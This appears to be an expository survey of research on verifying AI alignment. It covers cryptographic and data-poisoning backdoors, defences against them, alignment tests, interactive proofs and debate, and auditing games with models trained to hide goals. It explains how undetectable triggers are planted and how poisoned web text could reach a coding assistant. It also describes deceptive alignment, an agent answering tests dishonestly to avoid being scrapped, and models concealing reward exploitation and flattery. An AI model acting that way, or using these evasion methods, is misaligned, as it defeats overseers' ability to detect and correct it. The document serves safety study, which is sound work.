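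The backdoor relies on a digital signature scheme, which has three procedures:

1. Key generation produces a secret signing key and a matching public verification key.
2. Signing takes a message and the secret key, and produces a string of bits called a signature.
3. Verification takes a message, a signature and the public key, and accepts or rejects the signature.

The scheme is secure if nobody without the signing key can feasibly produce a new valid signature, even after seeing valid signatures on many messages of their choice. Software companies sign their updates this way so that a computer can check where an update came from.

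The company plants the backdoor by adding a verification step to a finished model. The new model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer specified in the message. Otherwise, it gives the original model's answer. In a prompt for the coding assistant, the signature could appear in a comment and look like a random identifier.

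The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. An evaluator who found such an input without the signing key would have forged a signature, which is infeasible if the scheme is secure. So any feasible series of tests will almost certainly give the same results for both models, even if the evaluator chooses each input based on earlier answers.

Cryptographers call such a pair computationally indistinguishable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in n, the number that sets the length of the keys. More exactly, the probability that any such algorithm outputs 1 must be almost the same whichever of the two it receives, and the difference must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n<sup>2</sup> and one over every higher power of n as n grows. An evaluator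 with unlimited time could try every possible signature, so this result, unlike Rice's theorem, depends on the evaluator having limited computing time.

Secure signature schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography also assumes that such functions exist. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but the result still holds if any secure signature scheme exists.

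The theorem adds little to the combination lock for a black-box evaluator who never sees a trigger, but it adds more for an evaluator who has the model's code. The code contains only the public key, so even this evaluator can't find a single trigger. Someone who intercepts signed inputs can't use them to make new ones. The attacker can turn any input into a trigger by changing only the bits that hold the signature and the desired answer.

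However, an evaluator who reads the code may notice the verification step and conclude that the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide this step. They show that it can fit into a network four layers deep. They think it might look natural inside a larger network, but they don't prove this.

Retraining might not remove the backdoor. An attacker can provably convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function and never changes under gradient descent, the standard training method. But a developer who tried to retrain such a network would see that training had no effect, which would be suspicious.

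### What the white-box result covers

A second construction hides the backdoor even from an evaluator who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer. The training program sets that layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. The attacker runs this program unchanged but supplies numbers that look random and contain a hidden pattern. Because of this pattern, adding a secret list of numbers to any input reverses the model's decision.

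Telling these numbers from truly random ones would be at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a single layer of ReLUs, based on a different assumption.

Suppose an efficient test is meant to certify that no small change to an input can reverse the model's decision. If the test is sound, it must reject the backdoored networks. Because it can't distinguish them from honestly trained networks, it must almost always reject the honest ones too, even if no small change would reverse their decisions. The NP-completeness result for ReLU networks implies only some such failures, but here the test rejects nearly every network that this training program produces.

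The result doesn't extend to language models, which have many layers that are all adjusted in training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker's change can subtract one from the other to get the secret. The attacker also has to control the random numbers used in training, so a client could prevent the attack by supplying them and verifying that the company ran the training program correctly.

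### Hidden in tests but common in use

Srivastava's bound for evaluators who choose their own inputs covers only triggers that are as rare in use as in tests. A separate theorem covers triggers that almost never appear in tests but appear in every real input. It uses a trapdoor one-way function, which only the holder of a secret can reverse.

Each input consists of two strings, and it is a trigger if the function turns the second string into the first. If each string has n bits, an evaluator who picks both at random has a 1 in 2<sup>n</sup> chance of finding a trigger. But someone who knows the secret and supplies the real inputs can work backwards from any first string to a matching second one, so the model passes its tests but misbehaves every time it is used.

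The theorem requires that the evaluator can't compute the function even in the easy direction. Otherwise, as Srivastava acknowledges, the evaluator could choose any second string, compute the first and submit the pair. This assumption makes the trapdoor unnecessary, because an attacker who keeps the function secret can make triggers in the same way.

The proof also omits a case. RSA, the best-known trapdoor function, maps 1 to 1 whatever the key, so an evaluator could find a trigger by submitting the pair (1, 1). A signature scheme avoids both problems, because the evaluator can know the whole verification procedure and still be unable to produce a valid signature.

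With either method, someone who has the secret must get text into the model's inputs. Ordinary users won't accidentally sign their prompts with an attacker's key. But if a coding assistant reads web pages and other people's code, an attacker may only have to publish something it will read.

### Judging one input at a time

A company doesn't need to find triggers in advance if it can recognise one when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game between an attacker and a defender. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group. The game concerns a class of functions that answer yes or no, such as all networks of a certain design:

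1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function from the class.
2. Chance picks one input from that source as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but can disagree with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's code.

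The trigger must be random because the defender would otherwise have no basis for telling the original function from the backdoored one. If two functions disagree on one input, there may be nothing in them that identifies the original, and an attacker who could choose the trigger freely could use either one as the original.

Whether the defender can win depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, suppose a class contains every rule that approves loans up to some limit and refuses larger ones. Some of these rules approve a given application and others refuse it, but no rule approves a larger application while refusing a smaller one. The VC dimension of this class is therefore 1.

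Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can almost always win if ε is small compared with 1/VC. If ε is not that small, the attacker can hide the change. Suppose the game uses only 1,000 inputs, and the class can produce every pattern of answers on them. The attacker changes the answer on one input, so ε is 1/1,000, which is no smaller than 1/VC. The new pattern is as ordinary as the old one, so the defender can do little better than guess.

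When ε is small enough, the defender can use a vote:

1. Draw random inputs and record the suspect function's answers. Use only about 1/(5ε) inputs, so that there is at most a one-in-five chance that any of them has an altered answer.
2. Use these answers alone to predict the answer to the input in question.
3. Repeat this many times with new random inputs and take the majority prediction.
4. Raise the alarm if the majority disagrees with the suspect function's own answer.

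The predictions reflect the function's usual behaviour, so they tend not to reproduce the exception the attacker added. If the attacker altered one input in a million and the VC dimension is 100, each prediction can use 200,000 inputs. With enough votes, the defender will be wrong at most about 0.15% of the time.

For large networks, the method is much more demanding. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, ε would have to be well below one in 100 billion, which a ten-token trigger easily satisfies. But to keep the error near 2%, the proof requires hundreds of new models, each trained on about 30 trillion of the suspect model's answers. Learning usually works much better in practice than such bounds imply, so the actual requirements might be lower.

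The best prediction method also takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for general circuits, which are networks of logic gates that can carry out any computation of limited size.

The proof needs one-way functions and an indistinguishability obfuscator. The obfuscator rewrites programs so that, when two programs compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell from the result which one was rewritten. Cryptographers have shown how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions.

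The attacker's original function is an obfuscated program that contains a secret key. Its answers look random to anyone without the key. To make the altered function, the attacker "punctures" the key so that it gives the right answer on every input except the trigger, and reveals nothing about the right answer there. The attacker then adds a wrong answer for the trigger as a special case and obfuscates the result.

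If the special case contained the right answer, the program would compute the same function as the original, and obfuscation would hide the change. Since the right answer looks like a random bit to anyone who has only the punctured key, the defender can't tell that the special case contains the wrong answer. Voting doesn't help an efficient defender, because no efficient algorithm can predict the answer on one input from the answers on others.

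This is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that a particular network is hard to defend. Christiano and colleagues give a fast defence for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. In a tree with 1,000 possible endings, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going through 30 or more questions. An attacker needs many questions to single out one rare input, so the defender can flag any input that goes through unusually many.

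This defence examines how the function reached its answer, and it takes no longer than running the tree once. A similar defence might work for neural networks, but unusual internal activity won't always reveal a trigger. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula that has a hidden exception even though every gate receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time.

### Backdoors planted through training data

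The attackers in these proofs write the function themselves or tamper with its random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only add examples to the training data. A secret rule determines which inputs are triggers, and the attacker's examples pair those inputs with a bad response. The rule might depend on a certain word, a writing style or the result of a secret calculation.

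Kaneko assumes that the rule affects training only through the labels, meaning which examples get the bad response. The examples must also come from the same source of inputs that will later show whether the backdoor works. The proof has three steps:

1. The attacker's training turns m labelled examples into a model that gives the bad response to nearly all triggers and to few other inputs.
2. Training on m examples and then checking for the bad response is therefore an efficient way to learn the rule.
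3. A defender with m labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers as well as the attacker's model does.

So an attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn. A secret key doesn't help, because it can affect the weights only through the labels. If the attacker puts the key in the prompt instead, a defender who can read the prompt will see it.

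But the defender needs labelled examples, including triggers, from the right source. An evaluator testing a new model usually has no triggers, and the theorem doesn't provide any. Kaneko says that access to the weights doesn't by itself supply them either, and suggests that defenders might get them from adversarial testing or investigating an attack. A developer who kept the training data also has the attacker's examples, though they may be hard to pick out from the rest.

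The result is about working out a rule from examples of its triggers, which is different from discovering that a backdoor exists. It therefore doesn't conflict with the signature construction, in which the attacker modifies the model directly.

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, it was a trigger if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Another experiment used three published attacks. Attacker and defender trained with equal numbers of examples, including 10,000 triggers in the results below. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

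| Rule for triggers | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One number in a secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models sorted 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, because they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic security, so this shows only that the models failed to learn the rule through ordinary training. Under both rules, about half of all lists were triggers, so the defender had far more triggers to work with than an evaluator looking for a rare one would have.

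Kaneko also varied the number of secret strings, from one to ten, that a text had to contain to be a trigger. With the true labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker to reach 95% accuracy. The defender then worked without them, using an existing tool to search the backdoored model for likely triggers and labelling each input by the model's response. With one or two strings, this worked as well as the true labels. With three to eight, it usually took about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples, which suggests that finding triggers was the harder part of the task.

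### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

Their method grew out of a way to correct faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 71, and asks for 20 + 71, which is 91, and 30 − 71, which is 59 modulo 100. The user then asks for 91 + 59, which is 50 modulo 100. The three answers are all correct about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum. An attacker who had corrupted only the answer to 20 + 30 would gain nothing, because the user almost never asks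 that question.

The same idea works for a machine learning model if the true answers are close to a linear function of the inputs. The defender picks two points on a straight line through the suspect input, chosen so that each point on its own looks like a random input. The model is probably accurate at both, so the defender can estimate the answer at the suspect input by extending the line through the model's two answers. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates.

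This requires no new training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the size of the input, but extending the line magnifies errors. If each input consists of 100 numbers, the basic method can guarantee an answer to within 1 unit only if the model is accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the method to polynomials. They also show how to rebuild a whole clean model when the true answers come mainly from a few strong patterns in yes-or-no inputs, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender uses the suspect model to find those patterns, then remeasures their strength with fresh data, so the new model doesn't depend on any special cases the attacker added.

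The defender assumes nothing about the attacker's intentions and can use random samples to check that the model is accurate on average. The guarantee depends on an assumption about the task, however. It is hard to apply to the coding assistant because the secure answer to one coding prompt isn't a simple combination of the answers to random prompts.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input. This can neutralise a backdoor that depends on tiny changes, but an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can use larger changes. For text, a company might have another model reword each prompt, which would invalidate an ordinary signature. However, an attacker could use an error-correcting code so that the signature survives some changes. Rewording could also change what the user is asking for.

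### Could ordinary training hide a behaviour like this?

These backdoors all need an attacker, but an evaluator may also worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well until it detects a sign that training is over. ARC treats this as a backdoor that ordinary training produces, with the sign as its trigger. ARC thinks training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated program in the proof. Less exact forms of hiding are more plausible, because researchers already struggle to understand how trained networks work.

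Kaneko's result with the hard rule supports the first half of this view, since training on 10,000 labelled triggers didn't teach the models to apply the rule. Ordinary training has no attacker supplying such examples, so it would be even less likely to build a secret cryptographic check into the weights.

But a model doesn't have to learn such a check from examples. A capable coding agent could run standard software to verify the signature on something such as a program released after its tests. An evaluator can't forge that signature, but they control the test computer and could make the software report that a false signature is valid. This could fool the agent unless it did the calculation itself.

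The voting defence may also fail against deceptive alignment. It works because the trigger is random, so models trained on a few random answers are unlikely to copy the exception. A deceptive model would choose its trigger by reasoning about its situation. If training led one model to reason this way, it might also lead the models that vote on its answers to do so.

Unlike the defender in the game, developers can observe the training process. In the proof about general circuits, a defender who had the original key could easily recognise the trigger by checking the program's answer against the right one. ARC suggests that records of a model's training might similarly make hidden behaviour detectable, even if the finished network is too obscure to analyse on its own.

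## Are there conditions under which a few questions do prove something?

A short test can prove that an agent is aligned if the evaluator already knows enough about how the agent's choices follow from its goals. Brown and colleagues worked out what the evaluator has to know, and compare the result to a driving test that any robot could take. Interactive proofs, an idea from theoretical computer science, work even if the one answering the questions lies, but the claim to be proved must be exact.

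### Two questions on an island

Brown and colleagues make two main assumptions. The first is that the agent is rational, meaning that it only picks actions that are best under its own reward function. The second is that this reward function is a weighted sum of features that the evaluator also uses, such as the colour of a square on a grid. The evaluator's list of weights, w, may differ from the agent's, w′.

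The evaluator doesn't have to find w′. It is enough to show that every policy that is best under w′ is also best under w. To do this, the evaluator takes a state, an action a that is best under w, and a worse action b. Let Φ<sub>a</sub> and Φ<sub>b</sub> be the total amounts of each feature the evaluator expects after each action, with later amounts discounted. The agent agrees with the evaluator about this choice if

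w′ · (Φ<sub>a</sub> − Φ<sub>b</sub>) > 0

Each such inequality holds in half of the space of possible weights. All of them hold where these half-spaces overlap, and Brown and colleagues prove that an agent whose weights lie in this overlap is aligned. Many of the inequalities follow from the others, so the evaluator can drop them and check the rest with a few questions, which are the same for every agent.

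One of their examples is a small island where the evaluator gives the goal 50 points, each land cell −1 and each water cell −50. Two questions are enough, each a choice between two routes. One checks that the agent prefers reaching the goal to crossing more land, and the other that it prefers crossing land to crossing water. Suppose the routes are the ones below, with no discounting.

| | Evaluator | Agent A | Agent B |
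|---|---|---|---|
| Points for goal, land, water | 50, −1, −50 | 10, −2, −30 | 50, −1, −2 |
| Straight to the goal, or one land cell first | 50 or 49 | 10 or 8 | 50 or 49 |
| To the goal over three land cells, or through one water cell | 47 or 0 | 4 or −20 | 47 or 48 |
| Result | | Passes | Fails |

Agent A assigns quite different points from the evaluator but makes the same choices. Agent B scores water lower than land, as it should, but not low enough to make it walk around the water. If avoiding any water cell on the island takes at most three land cells, these two answers determine what a rational agent will do from every starting point.

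The general proof has a gap when the evaluator rates two actions as equally good. Suppose a cleaning robot can take a detour to clean one of two rooms. The evaluator considers the detour wasteful and doesn't care which room the robot cleans. The test compares skipping the detour with taking it and cleaning whichever room the evaluator's own policy picks. A robot that strongly prefers the other room can pass and still take the detour. The evaluator can close the gap by repeating the comparison for every policy that is best under w.

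### Single actions and whole policies

An evaluator who can only watch single actions can never be completely certain, even on a tiny grid, because a policy can be random and a rare misstep may never show up. Assuming that the agent is rational doesn't help, since an indifferent agent might pick the right action each time by luck. More visits make such luck less likely but never impossible.

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing which states to test in this setting. The most accurate was to check what the agent would do at each step along a few informative routes. This was nearly perfect on random grids but occasionally passed a misaligned agent.

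An evaluator who can see the agent's whole policy in an environment, and can design that environment, needs only two of them. Brown and colleagues prove this for rewards that depend only on the state. The construction goes like this:

1. Rescale the evaluator's rewards so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1.
2. Build an environment in which the agent has two options in every other state. It can stay there forever, or it can gamble and end up forever in either the best state or the worst. Set the chance of the best state slightly below the current state's score, so that an agent with the evaluator's rewards would stay.
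3. Build a second environment in which this chance is slightly above the score, so that the same agent would gamble.

For a state that scores 0.3, the two chances might be 29% and 31%. An agent that refuses the 29% gamble and accepts the 31% one must itself score the state between 0.29 and 0.31. Two policies therefore determine the agent's score for every state to within 0.01. In any other environment made up of the same states, the agent's choices reduce the evaluator's total reward by at most 2% of the highest possible total.

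Checking a known reward function takes two environments, but each is a large test. With a million states, the evaluator has to see about two million choices. Finding an unknown reward function takes more environments, and Amin and Singh showed that the number is logarithmic. Both results have to exclude indifferent agents.

### A driving test with six questions

People usually can't write down their values as a list of weights, so Brown and colleagues also tried to build a test from a person's preferences. In a driving simulator, a program shows pairs of short drives near another car and asks the person which is better. It then turns the answers into a test by removing duplicates, near-ties and questions whose answers follow from the rest.

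The researchers first used a simulated person with a known reward function. The best tests classified every candidate agent correctly, and one of them needed only six questions, selected from 100. Each candidate was a reward function, and it counted as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on every clear-cut comparison in a set of at least 1,000. Six answers were therefore enough to predict all the others, but the researchers did not test how the candidates would drive in situations outside that set.

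In a pilot study with real preferences, the best accuracy at telling aligned candidates from misaligned ones was 72%, on a set chosen so that roughly half were aligned. The researchers supplied the preferences themselves. They labeled a candidate as aligned if a drive that was optimal under the candidate's reward function seemed reasonable to them, and misaligned if it didn't. They describe this procedure as unjustified, because a candidate might still behave badly in situations that a reasonable driver rarely gets into. Some of the 28% of candidates counted as misclassified may therefore have been mislabeled.

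### An agent that gives the answers the evaluator wants

In the driving experiment, a program worked out each candidate's answers from its reward function, so no candidate could lie, but a real agent might. Suppose agent B knows that the evaluator will scrap it if it chooses the water route. Answering is also an action with consequences, so if agent B would rather be deployed than scrapped, the rational answer is "land".

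Agent B can be perfectly rational and still break the assumption that an agent's answer depends only on how it rates the two routes. The two-environment theorem fails in the same way, because its proof treats the test environment as the agent's whole problem. An agent that expects to keep operating after the test is choosing between passing and failing, rather than between staying in a state forever and gambling.

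An honest agent can also pass wrongly if it cares about something the evaluator left out, such as whether anyone is monitoring it. If both routes in every question are equally monitored, this feature cancels out of the comparison and the test can't detect that the agent cares about it. Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the agent and the evaluator share the same features. They hope it can be met in practice, since some robots can already detect when their features fail to explain what a person wants and ask for new ones.

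### Proofs that don't need honesty

In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described interactive proofs, a method of questioning that works even if the respondent lies. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover, however powerful, can convince it of a false one except with a small probability.

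The standard example concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the renumbering. Nobody knows a short written proof that works for every pair of graphs that aren't isomorphic, but a conversation can establish it:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
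2. The verifier renumbers its points at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which graph it came from.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful prover can always tell which one was renumbered. If they are isomorphic, the renumbered graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. The chance that a false claim survives k rounds is therefore at most 2<sup>−k</sup>, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds.

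The prover can know that it is being tested, know the whole procedure and badly want to pass. None of this helps, because the only useful information is the result of the coin toss, which is hidden from the prover. Evaluation awareness therefore doesn't undermine this test, as it does many others.

However, a small chance of error has to remain. The lecture notes *Computational Complexity* point out that a verifier who insisted on never accepting a false claim could be convinced only of claims that already have short written proofs, so the conversation would add nothing.

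In the early 1990s, Adi Shamir completed the proof that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes the question of whether a ReLU network has an input in a given range that leads to a forbidden output. So a verifier who could never check such a network alone could still become convinced that it has no such input. But the prover has to do the work, and in the worst case the general method takes the prover exponential time.

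### Models that prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to act as the prover. The model gives an answer and then has to convince a verifier, a simple program that people wrote and analysed by hand.

Researchers tried this on greatest common divisors. Suppose the model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18. Its proof is the pair −1 and 3, because −1 × 48 + 3 × 18 = 6. Any number that divides both 48 and 18 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The verifier only has to check the sum and confirm that 6 divides both numbers, and no pair would let a wrong answer pass both checks.

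A small transformer with 6.3 million parameters got 99.8% of the answers right when it didn't have to prove them. After training on examples of valid proofs, it proved 60.3% of its answers. Further training that rewarded proofs the verifier accepted raised this to 78.3%. Training on proofs that included the intermediate steps worked best, producing a correct answer with a valid proof 96.0% of the time.

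The 96.0% is an average over one source of questions, but the verifier's guarantee applies to every question and every model. It certifies only that a particular answer is correct, and nothing about the model that produced it. A model with terrible goals could produce a valid proof that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6. Someone who uses only proven answers therefore doesn't need to trust the model, as with the filter that Melo and colleagues proposed.

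This works wherever people can define a correct answer. Amit and colleagues count systems that write computer-checkable mathematical proofs as models of the same kind. A coding assistant could likewise attach a proof that its program meets a written specification. The user would still have to make sure the specification rules out every security hole that matters.

### Proving how well a model performs

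Other interactive proofs are about a model's overall performance. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020), Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues imagine a client who pays a company to train a model. The client wants to know whether the model's error rate on some source of data is close to the lowest that any model of a given type could achieve.

The client can measure the error rate without help by trying the model on random examples. The difficulty is knowing what to compare it with. A 15% error rate could be superb for a hard problem or poor for an easy one, and finding the best possible rate might require as much data as training a model from scratch. How much a prover can help depends on the type of model:

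- For one family of simple rules based on thresholds, the client needs far less data to check the company's result than to learn a good rule.
- For another family, the company has to choose its own inputs and find out the right answers, but the client can check the result with random examples.
- For a third family, checking takes almost as much data as learning.

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives a protocol for every type of model. The client collects as much data as learning would require and sends it to the company, which then proves that its model is nearly the best possible on that data. The protocol saves the client only computing time.

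Claims about how often a model misbehaves are closer to what an alignment evaluator wants. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how to prove such a claim. Suppose a developer claims that 2% of a model's outputs are harmful. The developer and an auditor first agree on a fixed model, a source of inputs and a rule for judging outputs. In the simplest version of the proof, the auditor then picks a large random set of inputs, and the developer runs the model on all of them and reports a verdict for each output. The auditor checks that 2% of the verdicts are "harmful" and judges a few of the outputs again.

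This works because a developer who wants to shift the average by one percentage point has to falsify at least one verdict in 100. By the rule of three, rechecking 300 verdicts at random gives the auditor a 95% chance of catching a false one. In general, detecting an error of size g requires the developer to judge a number of outputs proportional to 1/g<sup>2</sup>, but the auditor has to recheck only a number proportional to 1/g. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can improve on these numbers by more than a constant factor.

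If the inputs have to come from real users, the auditor must still collect the whole set. No conversation with the developer can reduce the number of inputs it needs, except possibly when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a public program generates the inputs, the auditor needs to generate only those it will recheck. A lottery draw held after the developer has fixed the model could select the set, and many auditors could then reuse the developer's work.

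However, the certificate covers only the generated inputs. Suppose it establishes a harm rate of 2%, plus or minus one percentage point, and the probability of any event differs by at most five percentage points between generated and real inputs. The harm rate in real use could then be as high as 8%. The protocol doesn't measure how much the two sources differ, so an evaluator has to establish the five-point limit some other way.

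People also disagree about what counts as harmful. Couteau and colleagues allow for this, but their proof can detect an error only if it is more than twice the average disagreement. If the developer's judges and the auditor's judges disagree about 3% of outputs, the error must exceed six percentage points.

These protocols certify a rate. They establish the forecast claim with less effort and in a more trustworthy way, but like any random test, they would pass a model with a cryptographic backdoor.

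### Debate

Many questions about an AI system's work depend on human judgement, which nobody can write out as a series of logical steps. Researchers treat that judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. The general proof that interactive proofs cover all of PSPACE uses the inner workings of the computation, so it fails for computations that consult an oracle.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed to solve this by adding a second prover. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person judges. Suppose one of them claims that a long contract is sound. It splits this claim into smaller ones, and its opponent picks one to dispute. They repeat this until the disputed point is small enough for the person to settle. If the original claim is false, at least one of the smaller claims must be false at every stage, so an opponent who always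 picks a false one will win.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate covers exactly the problems in PSPACE. This result still holds when the computation consults an oracle, but it requires debaters with unlimited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) adds that the debaters must be equally capable and that one of them must be truthful, which may be unrealistic. Two copies of one model, for example, might both hide the same flaw.

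Beth Barnes described a further problem in 2020. A dishonest debater can make an argument with so many steps that nobody can find the false one. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but not which step to dispute. The "doubly-efficient" debate developed by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras works for systems with limited computing power, but *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) acknowledges that it solves a more limited class of problems.

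The 2025 protocol covers a broader class of problems, those that debaters can repeatedly break down into smaller ones. But it requires stability, which roughly means that slightly wrong answers to the smaller problems don't change the final answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) shows that stability is equivalent to a standard measure of how easily changes to parts of a function's input can flip its output.

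Chen, Kalai and Xi try to use a single prover. They cite a proof that this is impossible in general, because some computations give the wrong result if even one of the oracle's answers is wrong, so the verifier would have to check them all. It becomes possible if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong. The AI system carries out the whole computation and commits to a list of all the oracle's answers by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of it. It proves that these answers lead to the claimed result, and a person then checks a random few. Suppose the result can change only if more than 1% of the answers are wrong. If that many are wrong, 200 checks have at most a 14% chance of missing them all, and 600 checks have about a 0.2% chance.

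Their own motivating example, a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct, doesn't meet the condition, because a single wrong judgement can change the verdict. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority view, but with 1,000 clauses and five people judging each, changing three of the 5,000 answers can still flip the result. The protocol would then need more than 3,300 checks, whereas one person could judge every clause with 1,000. The same problem arises with security holes, since one is enough to make a program vulnerable. Debate is much better suited to such cases, provided the opponent can find the hole and will point it out.

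Chen, Kalai and Xi also have a protocol in which the verifier asks the oracle only one question. It requires the oracle's answers to follow a polynomial of fairly low degree, and the verifier's question is a random point on that polynomial. This could work for a database, but it makes little sense for a person, because most such points don't correspond to any question that someone could understand.

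Human judges also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. If a judge wrongly approves one bad clause in ten, a dishonest debater has at least a 10% chance of winning at the last step. A debater who knows which mistakes people tend to make could raise that chance by steering the debate towards them.

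### What a claim about values would have to state

In all these protocols, the verifier must know exactly what computation would settle the claim, even if that computation would take far too long to run. Chen, Kalai and Xi list as an open problem the case where nobody has a description of the computation. To prove that an AI system has good values, somebody would therefore first have to write a procedure that would give the right answer if people had unlimited time to follow it. A debate about whether a system is aligned can at best establish what answer that procedure would give.

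Some claims that matter for alignment can already take this form. A developer could claim that no prompt below a certain length makes the coding assistant write code that fails a given automatic security check. For a fixed model, this is a precise statement about a finite computation, and an interactive proof of it exists in principle. But the only known general strategy for the prover amounts to checking every such prompt, and the proof would not rule out security flaws that the check misses.

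A developer could also use Brown and colleagues' definition of alignment and claim that the system's policy is close to the best possible under a written reward function. If the tasks are limited in length and run in a simulator whose code both sides can read, this claim falls within PSPACE too. An interactive proof could then replace the assumption that the agent answers honestly, because the verifier would check the policy instead of asking about preferences. Someone would still have to write a reward function that captures what people want from the assistant and a simulator that captures the situations it will meet.

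A claim about the system's own goals is harder to put in this form. Many reward functions fit the same policy, so the policy alone doesn't make "this system is trying to write secure code" true or false, and no prover can establish the claim from it. A developer would have to add a definition, for example that a system's goal is whatever a certain pattern in its internal activity represents. A proof could then show that the pattern is present, but it would have to assume that the definition correctly identifies the system's goal, which is a scientific question.

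## How well do audits find goals that were deliberately hidden?

An alignment audit is an investigation of a model to find undesirable goals or hidden behaviours. When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, the auditors can't tell whether there was nothing to find or they missed it. Researchers avoid this problem with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a particular goal or behaviour and other people, who don't know what it is, try to find it. Because the first team knows the answer, researchers can measure how often a method succeeds by repeating the game.

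The game is too easy if the model reveals its secret when asked, so the first team usually also trains it not to. They usually do this by questioning the model in many ways and training it away from answers that reveal the secret.

In an influential 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way training rewards answers, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed had no access to the training data and had to work from what the model said. The data included documents describing the behaviour, so a team that could search it could find the answer in writing. But teams also differ in skill and luck, and one failure can't show how much of the difference was due to access.

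### Fifty-six models with secrets

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start afresh every time. They chose 14 behaviours to hide, such as flattering every user, giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on examples of it or on documents describing it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. This produced 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B.

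The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It chatted with the target and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

Three of the tools let the agent have the target continue raw text, write the user's next message instead of its own, or begin its answer with words the agent has chosen. A model that has learned to keep a secret in ordinary conversation may reveal it in these unfamiliar formats.

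| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
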